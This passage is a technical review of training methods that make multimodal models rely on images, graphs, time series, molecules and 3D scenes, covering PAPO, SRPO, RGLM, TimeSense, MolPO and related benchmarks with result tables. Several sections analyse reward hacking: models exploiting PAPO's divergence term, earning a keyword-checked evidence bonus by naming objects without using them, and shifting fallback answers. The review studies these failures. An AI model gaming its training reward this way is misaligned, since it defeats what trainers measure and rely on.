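The printed expression is still zero when the two predictions agree and positive when they differ, so it pushes training in roughly the intended direction. But it grows far faster as the masked probability approaches zero, which would make the exploitation described above much more rewarding.

The paper also prints the entropy terms H as the log-probability of the answer, without the minus sign that an estimate of entropy needs. With the sign restored, subtracting H(masked) makes the sampled answer more likely when the image is masked, which works against the KL term. With γ = 0.01 and η₂ = 0.03, which PAPO uses with some models, the two terms together lower a token's masked probability only if p is more than four times q. If the ratio were also corrected, they would never lower it. These conclusions follow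 from the printed formulas, and the released code may differ.

### How much PAPO improves accuracy

Wang and colleagues report average relative gains of 4.4 to 17.5% for PAPO over GRPO and DAPO. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that drops the penalty for moving away from the original model and skips questions whose sampled answers are all right or all wrong. The table gives average accuracies in per cent.

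| Baseline | Model | Baseline score | With PAPO | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 47.92 | 49.92 | 2.00 |
| GRPO | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 58.78 | 61.66 | 2.88 |
| GRPO | Qwen3-VL-2B | 46.84 | 49.30 | 2.46 |
| GRPO, no reference penalty | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 50.18 | 53.15 | 2.97 |
| GRPO, no reference penalty | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 61.30 | 61.47 | 0.17 |
| DAPO | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 52.40 | 55.24 | 2.84 |
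| DAPO | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 55.01 | 63.16 | 8.15 |
| DAPO with an entropy term | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 62.27 | 63.16 | 0.89 |

The 17.5% gain corresponds to 8.15 points over DAPO on the 7B model, but the DAPO baseline had collapsed during training. Adding an entropy term to DAPO, without any masked images, delayed the collapse and recovered 7.26 of the 8.15 points.

Much of the 7B model's average gain over GRPO comes from one counting benchmark, where accuracy rose from 73.9 to 89.8%. Without that benchmark, the average gain falls from 2.9 to 1.3 points. The 7B PAPO model also used entropy terms that the GRPO model lacked. The 3B model in the first row used no entropy terms, so its 2-point gain can be attributed more directly to the KL term.

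*Structured Role-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later found smaller gains on larger models. The 3B versions of PAPO beat GRPO by 2.4 points and DAPO by 2.1, but the 7B versions beat them by only 0.75 and 0.24. On Qwen3-VL-8B, PAPO was 0.07 points better than GRPO and 0.57 worse than DAPO. The models were tested with different prompts, so these small differences are uncertain in both directions.

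PAPO's additional pass through the model made each training step 19% longer on the 3B model and 42% longer on the 7B model.

### Sensitive to some changes, stable under others

*PRPO* (2026) points out that a large divergence under masking can mean either that the model reads the image carefully or just that small disturbances change its predictions. *Thinking with Deltas* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by adding a third version of each image, with noise that leaves its content recognisable. Its objective raises the divergence between the intact and masked predictions, as in PAPO, and lowers the divergence between the intact and noisy ones. It also keeps entropy terms and computes the divergences over the full distribution at each token, which avoids the problem with PAPO's estimator.

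On a 7B model, masking raised average accuracy on medical images from 70.4% to 74.3%, noise raised it to 73.0%, and the two together raised it to 76.4%. Masking 60% of the image worked best for mathematics, but 20% was better for medical images, where a small lesion can decide the answer. It is unclear how much noise adds in mathematics, because masking alone scores 64.0% in one table and 65.2% in another, and the second figure equals the full method's score.

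Gao and colleagues motivate their method with removal tests on models trained in the ordinary way. The GRPO model scored 62.0% on mathematics with the images and 58.3% without them. The DAPO model improved slightly when the images were removed, from 55.8% to 56.3%, and Gao and colleagues conclude that it had learned to treat images as noise. But its original scores match those of PAPO's collapsed DAPO model to the first decimal place on five of six benchmarks. Gao and colleagues say they retrained their baselines, so their DAPO model may have collapsed in the same way. If it did, its results are weak evidence about how successful training affects a model's use of images.

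### Changing the size of the update

Jiang and colleagues' method, SRPO, uses masked images without adding a term that the model can maximise. The model first describes the relevant parts of the image and then reasons to an answer. SRPO multiplies GRPO's advantage, which is the same for every token, by a separate weight for each token.

The method weights each token in the description by how much its probability drops when the image is masked, and each token in the reasoning by how much its probability drops when the description is removed. This split is based on a test of models without this training, where masking the image affected the description much more than the reasoning, while removing the description clearly affected the reasoning.

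Suppose masking halves the probability of one word in a right answer and doesn't affect another. Their scores are 2 and 1, with a mean of 1.5. With a weighting strength of 0.2, the first word's advantage is multiplied by 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.1 and the second's by 0.9. In a wrong answer the scores are inverted, so the word that depends on the image is penalised less.

The weights are always positive, so the objective never penalises an answer for being correct, whereas Xu's reward can. The weights also come from a frozen copy of the model, so an update can't increase the weights it is using by making the masked predictions worse.

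SRPO also penalises uncertain predictions, in a way similar to PAPO's entropy terms, and much of SRPO's improvement disappears without this penalty. The figures are average accuracies over nine benchmarks, in per cent.

| Training | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 43.01 | 50.81 |
| DAPO | 43.82 | 52.25 |
| SRPO | 48.12 | 54.96 |
| SRPO without weights from the masked image | 45.30 | 51.63 |
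| SRPO without weights from the removed description | 44.50 | 50.84 |
| SRPO without the uncertainty penalty | 44.12 | 50.70 |

Without the penalty, the 7B model does no better than GRPO. Removing either kind of weight while keeping the penalty also lowers the score by several points. There is no comparison with GRPO using the same penalty and no weights.

The trained 7B model was the most accurate with the original images and the least accurate with masked or mismatched ones. Jiang and colleagues caution that this could reflect greater vulnerability to corrupted images rather than better perception. They therefore had two other models check the descriptions for 100 questions from each of three benchmarks. SRPO's descriptions covered 2 to 5 points more of the relevant facts than DAPO's, and the share of responses with a confirmed visual error was 3 to 14 points lower. These results are better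 evidence of perception than a large drop in accuracy under masking, but they do not show that the better descriptions caused the better answers.

### Rewards for mentioning the evidence

Another approach, rewarding answers for citing visual evidence, is even easier to exploit. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide whether to answer or refuse potentially unsafe questions about images. They started with a reward for matching the reference answer and added a bonus for visual evidence, which a program checked by looking for keywords. They then used a much larger model to judge how many responses earned reward without doing the task properly.

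| Model size | Reward hacking without the bonus | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 2B | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4B | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8B | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32B | 11.9% | 14.1% |

The bonus made reward hacking slightly more common at every size, and a model could earn it by naming objects without using them. When a model replaced the keyword check as the judge of the evidence, reward hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. Yao and colleagues conclude that whether such a reward helps depends on how reliable the check is. But the second test used questions about charts, so the task changed along with the check. They also used the same model as the judge in training and as an evaluator, so the trained model may partly have learned what that judge rewards.

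### When the corrupted input is a graph or a series

All of these experiments used images or video, and it is unclear whether anyone has trained a graph or time-series model with a penalty like Xu's or a divergence term like PAPO's. The closest methods are S-GRPO and MolPO, a preference-pair method for molecules.

Masking a picture visibly damages it, whereas a road map with some roads deleted is still a valid road map. In the traffic example, congestion travels from Node 4 through Node 1 to Node 2. If each road is deleted with probability 0.6, both roads on this route remain 16% of the time. Node 4 is then still the right answer, so the model should keep it. Xu's penalty would punish the model for keeping it, and PAPO would push the model towards changing its prediction.

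For many graph questions, a program can compute the right answer after the graph is edited, so training could penalise an unchanged answer only when the right answer has changed. Randomly masking an image provides no way to check this. Training could also replace the noisy images of Gao and colleagues with edits that should not affect the answer, such as renumbering the junctions.

The choice of what to corrupt is just as important. Masking the series would encourage the model to depend on them, but a model that picks Node 5 for its tall surge already depends on them. To discourage that shortcut, the map has to change while the series stay the same. Any copy of the corrupted information, such as a written list of edges or the scaling factors in ChatTS's prompt, has to change as well.

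A model can easily increase the divergence by changing only its fallback answer, the one it gives when the input is missing. In the anomaly test, ChatTS called every case "anomalous" without a series, and it usually gave the same answer with the series present. If training made it say "normal" whenever the series was missing, its intact and corrupted predictions would differ sharply, but it would be no better at finding anomalies.

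Copying is also a problem because STReasoner usually begins its answers by restating the edges. A copied edge might have a probability of 0.99 with the map and 0.05 without it, so copied edges could supply most of the divergence even if the rest of the answer ignored them. *CPPO* (2026) applies its contrast between intact and corrupted images only to the tokens that depend most on the image, but on a road map those tokens could be the copied edges. SRPO's separate treatment of the reasoning is more promising, although removing the restated edges reveals little if the model can still read the original list in the prompt.

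## Training the model to reconstruct its structured input

Besides comparing intact and corrupted input, researchers can push a model to use its structured input by adding a second training task. A small decoder rebuilds the graph or series from the language model's states at the corresponding tokens, so supervision no longer comes from text alone. The reconstruction error stays large until those states retain the graph or series, even if the model has already removed most of its answer error by using the wording.

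### Three ways to rebuild a graph

RGLM, the method that Zhang and colleagues derived from their analysis of text supervision, uses LLaGA's template with two steps and ten neighbours per node. They train the projector and fine-tune the language model with LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. The total loss is

L = L_text + L_graph

The first term is the usual next-token loss on the answer. The second compares a reconstruction with a target computed from the graph.

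A node can fill several places in the template, so RGLM averages the model's output states over them:

h(v) = mean of the states at all places that hold node v

In the earlier LLaGA example, the sequence was A, B, C, D, A, G, blank, A, blank, blank, A, E, F. A appears four times, so h(A) is the mean of four states, while h(D) and h(E) are each a single state. The model reads from left to right, so D's state can't contain anything about E, which comes eight places later. For a decoder to recover the edge between D and E, E's state has to encode that E belongs under D.

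The three variants of RGLM differ in their targets. The Decoder variant rebuilds the raw input, using one small network for each node's text vector z and another for the edges:

L_graph = λ₁ × mean ‖decoded vector − z‖² + λ₂ × edge loss

edge loss = −mean log p(true edges) − mean log(1 − p(non-edges))

Here p is the probability that the second network assigns to an edge. If it assigned 0.5 to every pair, the edge loss would be 1.39.

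The Similarizer instead uses a vector e for each node, which comes from a separately trained graph neural network. A small network s maps h to the same space, and the loss falls as the two vectors point in more similar directions:

L_graph = λ × (1 − cos(s(h), e))

The Denoiser mixes e with random noise ε and trains a network f to work out the noise from the mixture, h and the noise level t:

noisy e = √a × e + √(1 − a) × ε

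L_graph = λ × mean ‖f(noisy e, h, t) − ε‖²

The number a sets how much of e remains at noise level t. The more information h contains about e, the easier it is to tell which part of the mixture is noise.

Some of these targets do not measure how well the model retains connections. The graph neural network learned its vectors by predicting hidden category labels, so the Similarizer and Denoiser partly train the language model to imitate another classifier. The Decoder's target can include edges that the template cannot show, because Zhang and colleagues define the subgraph as including every edge among its nodes, and the template has no way to show one between E and F. The model can only guess such an edge from the two papers' text, and doing so will lower the loss because linked papers often share a subject.

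### RGLM's results

The table compares the percentage accuracy of the variants with that of LLaGA. OGBN-Arxiv is a large citation network, and the Reddit task is to distinguish popular users from ordinary ones.

| Task | LLaGA | Decoder | Similarizer | Denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categories, Cora | 88.75 | 89.85 | 89.67 | 90.22 |
| Categories, Pubmed | 90.34 | 91.15 | 91.61 | 90.95 |
| Categories, OGBN-Arxiv | 74.61 | 75.00 | 75.14 | 75.10 |
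| Categories, Reddit | 66.38 | 68.64 | 66.79 | 67.64 |
| Categories, Cora, trained on Cora and Pubmed | 88.53 | 89.67 | 88.93 | 90.04 |
| Categories, Pubmed, trained on Cora and Pubmed | 89.60 | 90.37 | 91.18 | 90.34 |
| Links, Cora | 82.21 | 88.97 | 89.85 | 89.71 |
| Links, Pubmed | 91.78 | 94.84 | 94.67 | 94.67 |
| Links, Reddit | 79.73 | 81.90 | 81.83 | 81.86 |

Every variant beats LLaGA on every task, but the gains in predicting categories are only 0.4 to 2.3 points. On Cora, the largest category gain is 8 papers out of 542, and an ordinary graph neural network already scored 89.30%. The gains in predicting links are larger, at 2.1 to 7.6 points. Practice at rebuilding edges doesn't seem to explain them, since the two variants that don't rebuild edges did about as well as the one that does.

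LLaGA is also an imperfect baseline, because its standard training keeps the language model frozen while RGLM fine-tunes it. A better comparison is RGLM without the reconstruction loss. Zhang and colleagues report that adding the loss consistently improved on this version, including with two other language models, and that the Decoder did best with both of its losses. They also replaced the graph neural network's vectors with each node's own text vector, which contains no information about connections. The Similarizer and Denoiser still improved in most cases, so much of the benefit doesn't seem to depend on retaining the graph's structure.

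Text supervision alone can produce gains of a similar size. In the GTEval study, Zhang and colleagues retrained LLaGA on more varied instructions, and its accuracy on the original task rose from 92.13% to 95.18% on Pubmed and from 74.36% to 75.61% on OGBN-Arxiv. Both retrained scores are higher than RGLM's best, although the two studies used different setups.

The RGLM paper tests zero-shot transfer by training on paper descriptions and links in OGBN-Arxiv, then testing category and link prediction on Cora and Pubmed. It concludes that all three variants transfer well, but the datasets are all citation networks, so the model could be transferring what it learned about papers' text.

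They also found that the last token before the answer attended more to graph tokens in RGLM than in LLaGA, and they take this as a sign of better graph comprehension. But graph tokens are the only source of information about the paper being classified in these prompts, so LLaGA could not have reached 88.75% on Cora while ignoring them. The graph tokens contain both each node's text vector and the connections between nodes, and total attention to the tokens doesn't show which of the two the model is using.

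### A higher ceiling

The theoretical case for RGLM is a bound on I(x; G | T), which is how much the graph tokens help predict the next word once the text is known:

I(x; G | T) ≤ I(input graph; G)

As before, G stands for the model's states at the graph tokens, so the right-hand side is how much information those states retain about the graph. The bound is correct because the states can't pass on information they don't contain. Zhang and colleagues show that lowering the reconstruction loss raises a lower limit on the right-hand side.

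This matters only if that ceiling was limiting the model. The graph's contribution also can't exceed the uncertainty the text leaves about the answer. In the traffic example, five junctions allow 20 possible one-way roads. If each road exists independently with probability 0.5, the whole map contains 20 bits. The answer contains 1 bit, and the wording leaves only 0.1 bits of that uncertain. Even if reconstruction doubled what the states retain, from 10 bits to 20, the map could add at most 0.1 bits about the answer. In real classification tasks, the answer also contains much less information than the graph, since a choice among Cora's seven categories contains at most 2.8 bits.

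Mutual information also counts everything that could in principle be extracted, however hard that is. Two different sequences of graph tokens will rarely produce exactly the same states, so the ceiling may be close to its maximum before any reconstruction training. The training probably just makes the information easier for a small network to read.

Reconstruction could help by raising the map's strength. In the two-weight model of shortcut learning, the wording contributed 90 times as much as the map after the first step. If reconstruction raised the map's strength from 0.1 to 0.5, that ratio would fall to 3.6. The model would still learn the wording first, but the map would lag much less. This is a better argument for RGLM than the bound, though it is a hypothesis about learning speed that the experiments don't test.

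The combined loss does not force the model to base its answer on the structure it retains. For example, a model's state for each junction could have two halves, one for the district's description and one for a list of the junction's roads. The edge decoder could read only the second half and rebuild every road perfectly, while the answer depended only on the first. If a road closed, the second half would change and the decoder would produce the new map, but the model would still answer "Node 4" because Node 4 is residential.

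A model that traced the roads would also have an edge loss of zero. The two models' total losses would differ only by the 0.1 bits per question that the map removes from the text loss, the same difference as without the reconstruction task.

The architecture allows this separation. In a transformer, each layer's attention reads states from the layer below. RGLM's decoder receives the last layer's states at the graph tokens, but no later token reads those states, so the answer can draw only on the graph tokens' states in earlier layers. The information the decoder recovers must have passed through those earlier layers, but not necessarily in a form that the answer uses.

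### Rebuilding a series

TimeSense, by a different group of Zhang and colleagues, applies the same idea to time series. It first attaches an index to each value, so that 310, 305, 320 becomes (0, 310), (1, 305), (2, 320). This keeps each value's absolute position when the system cuts the series into patches, of eight values in the main model. A small network turns each patch into a token. At the other end, another small network turns the language model's output state at each series token back into eight values, and joining the patches gives a reconstruction X̂ of the series X. The loss is

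L = L_text + ‖X̂ − X‖² + ‖F(X̂) − F(X)‖²

F is the discrete Fourier transform, which describes a series as a sum of waves. Zhang and colleagues add this term because small, rapid variations contribute little to the ordinary squared error.

However, the Fourier term as printed can't give those variations extra weight. By Parseval's theorem, the squared error after this transform equals the ordinary squared error times the length of the series. For two values with errors of 1 and −1, the ordinary error is 2. The transform gives their sum, 0, and their difference, 2, so the Fourier error is 4. For a series of 256 values, the two terms add up to 257 times the first. The Fourier term therefore gives reconstruction more weight relative to the text loss, which may be what helped. The released code may differ, and a version with absolute instead of squared differences would not reduce to a multiple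 of the ordinary error.

Other systems explicitly balance the text and series losses. Quinlan, Levasseur and colleagues (2026), in *Chronicle*, train a small model from scratch on text and series and multiply the series loss by 2.5 because it is much smaller than the text loss. *TimeBraid* (2026) multiplies its series loss by 0.5 and caps it, after finding that naive joint training was ineffective. The cap stops one difficult series from dominating an update. For example, a cap of 2 scales a response's series loss of 8 down to a quarter of its value.

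Zhang and colleagues test TimeSense on their own benchmark, EvalTS. Its ten tasks include finding extremes, spikes and change points, comparing trends, detecting anomalies and ranking root causes. Four of the tasks have separate versions for single and multiple series, so there are 14 published scores, each from 0 to 1. The last column below gives their average.

| Model | Change points, several series | Spikes, one series | Relative change | Anomalies | Average |
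|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeSense-14B | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Without the Fourier term | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Without reconstruction | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| Without the index | 0.47 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| TimeSense-7B | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| ChatTS | 0.06 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.38 |

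Reconstruction raises the average score by 0.20, a far larger effect than in RGLM. It makes almost no difference to finding extremes and overall trends, where scores were already close to 1. But TimeSense leads ChatTS by 0.27 even without reconstruction, and both start from the same language model. An obvious reason is that the generator used to create the benchmark also produced 100,000 of TimeSense's training examples.

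A reconstruction loss also can't make up for a coarse encoding. The score for change points in a single series fell from 0.98 to 0.31 when patches held 32 values instead of 8.

The 7-billion-parameter version scored 0.05 on that same task, against 0.98 for the larger model. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to model size. The smaller model may have failed to retain the change points, or it may have retained them but been unable to use them. Comparing the two models' reconstruction errors would help to determine which.

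TimeSense's reconstruction task is also fairly easy to satisfy. Each state only has to reproduce the patch that entered at the same position, so the model can pass every patch through unchanged without comparing any of them. The task also doesn't discourage temporal shortcuts. A model that picks Node 5 for its tall surge has to retain that surge, so a better copy of the series would be just as useful to it.

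### Predicting the next patch

A model cannot simply copy its input when it has to predict the next patch. *Lotus* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses this target in its first training stage, where 60% of the steps are forecasting and the rest are captions and questions. A decoder predicts each patch from the language model's final states at the earlier patches. The second stage discards the decoder and trains on text answers alone.

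With a 270-million-parameter language model, Lotus averaged 55.2% on six tests, compared with 51.8% when the first stage used only language for the same number of steps. The gain was 2 to 6 points on tests of movement, sleep and heart signals, and close to zero on general multiple-choice questions. The language-only model was not trained on the forecasting data, which included over 800,000 synthetic series, so it differs from Lotus in data as well as in objective.

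After training, Do and colleagues tested Lotus on corrupted input by shuffling the patches, replacing the signal with noise or setting it to zero. Accuracy at recognising activities fell from 58.4% to between 26.5% and 32.2%; always choosing the most common activity would give 28.3%. For sleep stages, accuracy fell from 70.5% to 45.2% under all three changes, almost exactly the share of the most common stage. Lotus clearly depends on the signal, although the identical sleep-stage scores suggest that it defaults to one answer when the input is unusual.

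However, they corrupted the input only for the full model. The version trained on language alone might have lost just as much performance, since the prompts for these tasks contain little information about the person's activity or sleep stage. Showing that forecasting makes the model rely more on the signal would require corrupting the input for both versions.

### Information that a model holds but doesn't use

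Work on images shows how large the gap can be between the information a model retains and the information it uses. In *Seeing or Knowing?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave three models pictures of animals with the wrong number of legs, and the models almost never reported the number correctly. The researchers then froze the models and trained a separate image generator, using only ordinary photographs, to redraw pictures from the final-layer image tokens. Human annotators found the altered number of legs in 93 to 98% of the redrawn animals. The models had answered from what they had learned about animals, even though their image tokens still contained the altered leg count.

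The result shows that a decoder can succeed on a model's states even when the model's answer doesn't use what they contain. These models had no reconstruction loss, so it doesn't show that training with one would fail. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) also found that models underused the information in their image tokens, on all four tasks it tested. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) found that models did worse with shapes and faces they couldn't name, even when their internal representations held what the task required. Fine-tuning directly on the task helped. Li and colleagues likewise found that fine-tuning on conflicts between image and prior knowledge made models better at following whichever source the instruction specified.

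The GTEval study had already found that graph tokens contained relevant information and that models used it unevenly. Several of RGLM's researchers worked on that study, but RGLM was not among the six models it tested.

Neither the RGLM paper nor the TimeSense paper reports testing the trained model with its structured input removed or corrupted. Their ablations retrain the model without a loss or a component, which measures how much that part contributes to accuracy. *MMTA* (2026), a benchmark that combines series, text and images, similarly distinguishes retraining without an input, which measures what the input contributes, from removing it only at test time, which measures how far the trained model relies on it.

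The reconstruction decoder would help show why a model fails such a test. Suppose researchers edit the road map as before, so that the right answer changes from Node 4 to Node 3. If the decoder still produces the old road, the model has not registered the edit. If the decoder produces the new road but the model still answers "Node 4", the model has retained the map without using it. Running the same edits on a model trained without the reconstruction loss would show whether the loss makes a model more likely to update its answer correctly.

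## Preference pairs and reweighted examples

A reconstruction loss can make a model retain a structure without making its answers depend on that structure. Preference pairs act on the answers directly, by training the model to assign the right answer a higher probability when given the true structure than when given a damaged one. Reweighting gives more influence to training examples on which a text-only model does poorly, without changing the inputs.

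### One answer, two molecules

Ordinary preference training gives a model two answers to the same question and teaches it to prefer the better one. In *Mol-LLM*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2025) keep the answer fixed and vary the input. Their 7-billion-parameter model receives each molecule both as 32 graph tokens and as a string in SELFIES, a text notation for atoms, branches and rings.

They first tested whether a model trained with ordinary SFT used the graph. For each question, they compared the probability the model gave the right answer with the true graph and with a damaged one, keeping the string the same. A model that ignores the graph should give the right answer a higher probability with the true graph about half the time. On most tasks, the SFT model was close to that rate.

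Their remedy, molecular structure preference optimization (MolPO), scores the right answer with each graph:

r = β × average log-probability of the answer's tokens

L_MolPO = −log σ( min( r(true) − r(damaged), λ_clip × |r(true)| ) − γ )

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The margin γ is a fraction of the average size of r(true) for that kind of task, because typical log-probabilities differ greatly between tasks. The total loss is the SFT loss plus 0.25 times L_MolPO.

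In Lee and colleagues' illustration, the model must describe benzoic acid, a benzene ring with a carboxyl group attached. The damaged graph lacks the carboxyl group, so the description no longer matches the graph. The numbers below are invented, with β = 1, λ_clip = 1 and γ = 0.125.

| Stage | r(true) | r(damaged) | Difference | After the cap | L_MolPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −0.5 | −0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.71 |
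| Damaged graph counts against the answer | −0.5 | −0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.57 |
| Damaged graph counts heavily against it | −0.5 | −1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.52 |
| Answer less likely with both graphs | −0.8 | −1.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.41 |

Lee and colleagues added the cap because lowering r(damaged) is easier than raising r(true). The same weakness let a model exploit PAPO's divergence. In the third row, lowering r(damaged) below −1.0 gains nothing, as intended.

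The last row shows that making the model worse with the true graph lowers L_MolPO further, because the cap is proportional to |r(true)|, which grows as the right answer becomes less likely. The SFT loss prevents this here, since it rises by at least 0.3 between the last two rows while the weighted MolPO loss falls by only 0.03. Treating the cap as a constant when computing the gradient would remove this side effect, and the released code may do so.

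### What the damage has to change

Lee and colleagues damage a molecule using a standard list of chemical substructures called MACCS keys. They remove a random 30% of the substructures the molecule contains and attach, at random positions, others that it lacks. The method needs few resources and works for any task, but it doesn't check that the right answer has changed.

In some tasks, such as predicting a reaction's product, altering the starting molecule nearly always changes the correct answer, but the answer to a yes-or-no question may stay the same. Nearly all the compounds in the HIV data are inactive, so a randomly altered version of an inactive one is almost certainly inactive too. MolPO then trains the model to be less confident in "no" even though that answer is still correct.

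This could help explain why the full model scored 0.3 to 3.2 points lower than a string-only version on four of the five property classification tasks, and only 0.2 points higher on the fifth. Lee and colleagues instead point to the size of the datasets. More than half have only about 1,000 examples, and a model trained on so few molecules may treat any unfamiliar molecule as a damaged one. The two problems could both be present, and testing MolPO only with damage known to change the answer would help distinguish them.

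MolPO made the model better at telling true graphs from damaged ones, but it trains the model to do this with the same kind of damage, so the result shows only that the model learned its training task. The model could also have learned to lower its confidence in any answer when the graph and the string disagree. That would not help in ordinary use, where the two always agree.

### Gains from a graph that the string already contains

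Lee and colleagues compute the graph from a SELFIES string, which already specifies the molecule's bonds, so a model that relies more on the graph is not necessarily better. Relying on the graph could still help if the graph tokens make the structure easier to use, but only accuracy measurements can show whether it does.

The table combines two of their comparisons. The first two rows give prediction errors, where lower is better, and the rest give the percentage of exactly correct answers. In rows with two figures, each figure comes from a different dataset.

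| Task | String only | String and graph, SFT | String and graph, SFT and MolPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solubility (error) | 1.36 | 1.36 | 1.28 |
| Lipophilicity (error) | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Predict a reaction's product | 89.3 / 58.4 | 90.7 / 59.8 | 91.1 / 60.1 |
| Work back to the reactants | 51.0 / 36.3 | 52.9 / 36.8 | 53.8 / 37.7 |
| Name the reagents | 20.2 | 22.0 | 22.5 |
| Design a molecule from a description | 43.1 / 36.2 | 42.6 / 35.5 | 44.3 / 36.8 |

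On the reaction tasks, adding the graph with ordinary SFT gained 0.5 to 1.9 points, and MolPO added another 0.3 to 0.9. Most of the gain usually came from adding the graph, even without MolPO, which suggests that SFT had not made the model ignore the graph completely. Some of the MolPO gains are also tiny, such as 5 questions out of 1,000 in naming reagents.

The last row is a useful control because its prompts contain no graph. MolPO still raised scores there by 1.7 and 1.3 points, more than on any reaction task. Either training on the other tasks improved the model's general knowledge of molecules, or differences this large arise by chance between training runs. Either way, the smaller gains on reactions are weak evidence that the model uses the graph better. The lower errors for solubility and lipophilicity are more promising, because adding the graph without MolPO had not reduced them.

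Lee and colleagues also credit MolPO with better generalisation to new kinds of molecules. On an unfamiliar solubility dataset, the error was 1.32 for LlaSMol, an earlier string-only model, 1.10 for their own string-only version and 1.02 for their full model. The graph and MolPO together therefore account for about a quarter of the improvement over LlaSMol. When the task was to predict the reactants of unfamiliar reactions, LlaSMol scored 47.3%, the string-only version 72.7% and the full model 73.8%.

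Earlier models may have ignored graphs partly because poor encoders produced graph tokens with almost no information the language model could use. When Lee and colleagues trained models on the graph alone, without the SELFIES string, two published encoders did no better than one that started from random weights. Their own encoder, which was first trained to recognise 72 chemical groups and reconstruct the SELFIES string, did better.

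### Questions about rooms, without the room

The molecule's string and graph contain the same information, but the text of a question about a scanned room shouldn't reveal where the furniture is. SQA3D, a widely used benchmark, describes where a person is standing in a room and which way they are facing, then asks, for example, what is on their right.

Ma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do 3D Large Language Models Really Understand 3D Spatial Relationships?*, fine-tuned blind versions of two models on the questions and answers alone. The blind version of LEO scored 50.6%, compared with 52.2% for LEO itself. On another benchmark, ScanQA, it was slightly ahead, with 33.0% against 32.3%. The scene did more for a newer model, Chat-Scene, which scored 57.2% with it and 51.4% when trained without it. (All these scores use a slightly lenient form of exact matching.)

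Like other blind-model results, this one shows how well a model can do from the text alone, but doesn't show whether LEO uses the scene. When Ma and colleagues tested LEO itself, its score fell from 52.2% to 43.3% without the scene and to 46.7% with a shuffled one. LEO therefore relied on the scene for some of its answers, although a model trained without it could do almost as well.

Real-3DQA is a harder benchmark made by filtering SQA3D. The filter used three models (LEO, Chat-Scene and 3D-LLM) and a trained blind version of each. It removed every question that a model and its blind version both answered correctly, as well as questions that GPT-4o-mini could answer from the text. One removed question asks which instrument in front of you is ebony and ivory. The filter left 1,485 of the 3,519 questions.

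| Model | SQA3D (%) | Real-3DQA (%) | Relative drop | Used for filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D-LLM | 49.6 | 10.4 | 79% | Yes |
| Chat-3D v2 | 48.1 | 9.7 | 80% | No |
| LEO | 52.2 | 19.1 | 63% | Yes |
| Chat-Scene | 57.2 | 22.1 | 61% | Yes |
| GPT4Scene | 63.3 | 36.9 | 42% | No |

### Why the filtered scores had to fall

Deleting questions that a model answered correctly lowers its score by construction, which weakens Ma and colleagues' interpretation of a drop of over 60% as a sign that the models are brittle. Suppose a model and its blind version each answer 50 of 100 questions correctly, including 40 that both get right. Deleting those 40 leaves the model with 10 right answers out of 60, or 17%. Its score has fallen by two-thirds, although its answers haven't changed.

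More generally, if a model gets a share a of the questions right, and both versions get a share c right, the new score is

(a − c) / (1 − c)

The filtered score is always below a, unless the model is perfect or the two versions share no right answers. It falls even if the text contains no clues. If two models each got a random half of 100 questions right, they would share about 25 right answers, and the filter would lower each score from 50% to 33%.

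The formula doesn't apply directly to Chat-3D v2 and GPT4Scene, which weren't used in the filtering. But questions that other models answer correctly tend to be easier for every model, so some drop was likely for these two as well. To measure how much of the drop comes from text clues, one could repeat the filtering with two separately trained copies of the full model instead of a full and a blind one. Only the extra drop under the full-and-blind filter could be attributed to text clues.

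Scores on Real-3DQA are more informative when compared with those of the blind models. LEO got 19.1% of the remaining questions right, and blind LEO got 13.6%. If Ma and colleagues scored the same trained models throughout, the two versions must have answered different questions correctly, because the filter deleted every question that both got right. In that case, LEO with the scene answered about 280 questions that its blind version missed, but it missed about 200 that the blind version got right. The scene gives a small net benefit, and many of the right answers from either version could be lucky guesses.

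### Turning the observer around

Ma and colleagues also tested whether models keep track of a room as the observer turns. They rewrote the description to turn the person 90, 180 or 270 degrees from the original direction, kept the question the same and updated the answer, since a whiteboard on the right, for example, is no longer on the right after a turn. Experts checked the results and kept 750 groups of four questions.

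The viewpoint-rotation score is based on Pₖ, the percentage of groups in which the model gets at least k questions right:

score = (P₁ + P₂ + P₃ + P₄) / 4

The average of P₁ to P₄ is the same as ordinary accuracy, although Ma and colleagues describe it as stricter because it penalises inconsistency. A group with three right answers counts towards P₁, P₂ and P₃ but not P₄, so it adds three quarters of a point, as it would if each question were scored separately. A model that gets one question right in every group scores 25%, and so does a model that gets all four right in a quarter of the groups and none in the rest.

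The separate percentages do measure consistency. This is how LEO's compare with what independent answers at the same accuracy would give.

| Right answers in the group | LEO | Independent answers |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 46.9% | 45.9% |
| At least 2 | 8.1% | 10.0% |
| At least 3 | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| All 4 | 0.4% | 0.04% |

LEO's low accuracy of 14.3% therefore explains most of the steep fall. But a model that understood some of the rooms would answer all four questions correctly in those rooms and few in the others, and LEO's results show very little of that pattern.

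Models may fail the rotation test because they ignore the written description of the observer, not because of the 3D input. Turning the observer changes only that description, not the scene, so a model that ignores which way the observer is facing can't pass, however well it interprets the scene. When Ma and colleagues removed the description from the original SQA3D questions, LEO's score fell only from 52.2% to 51.7%.

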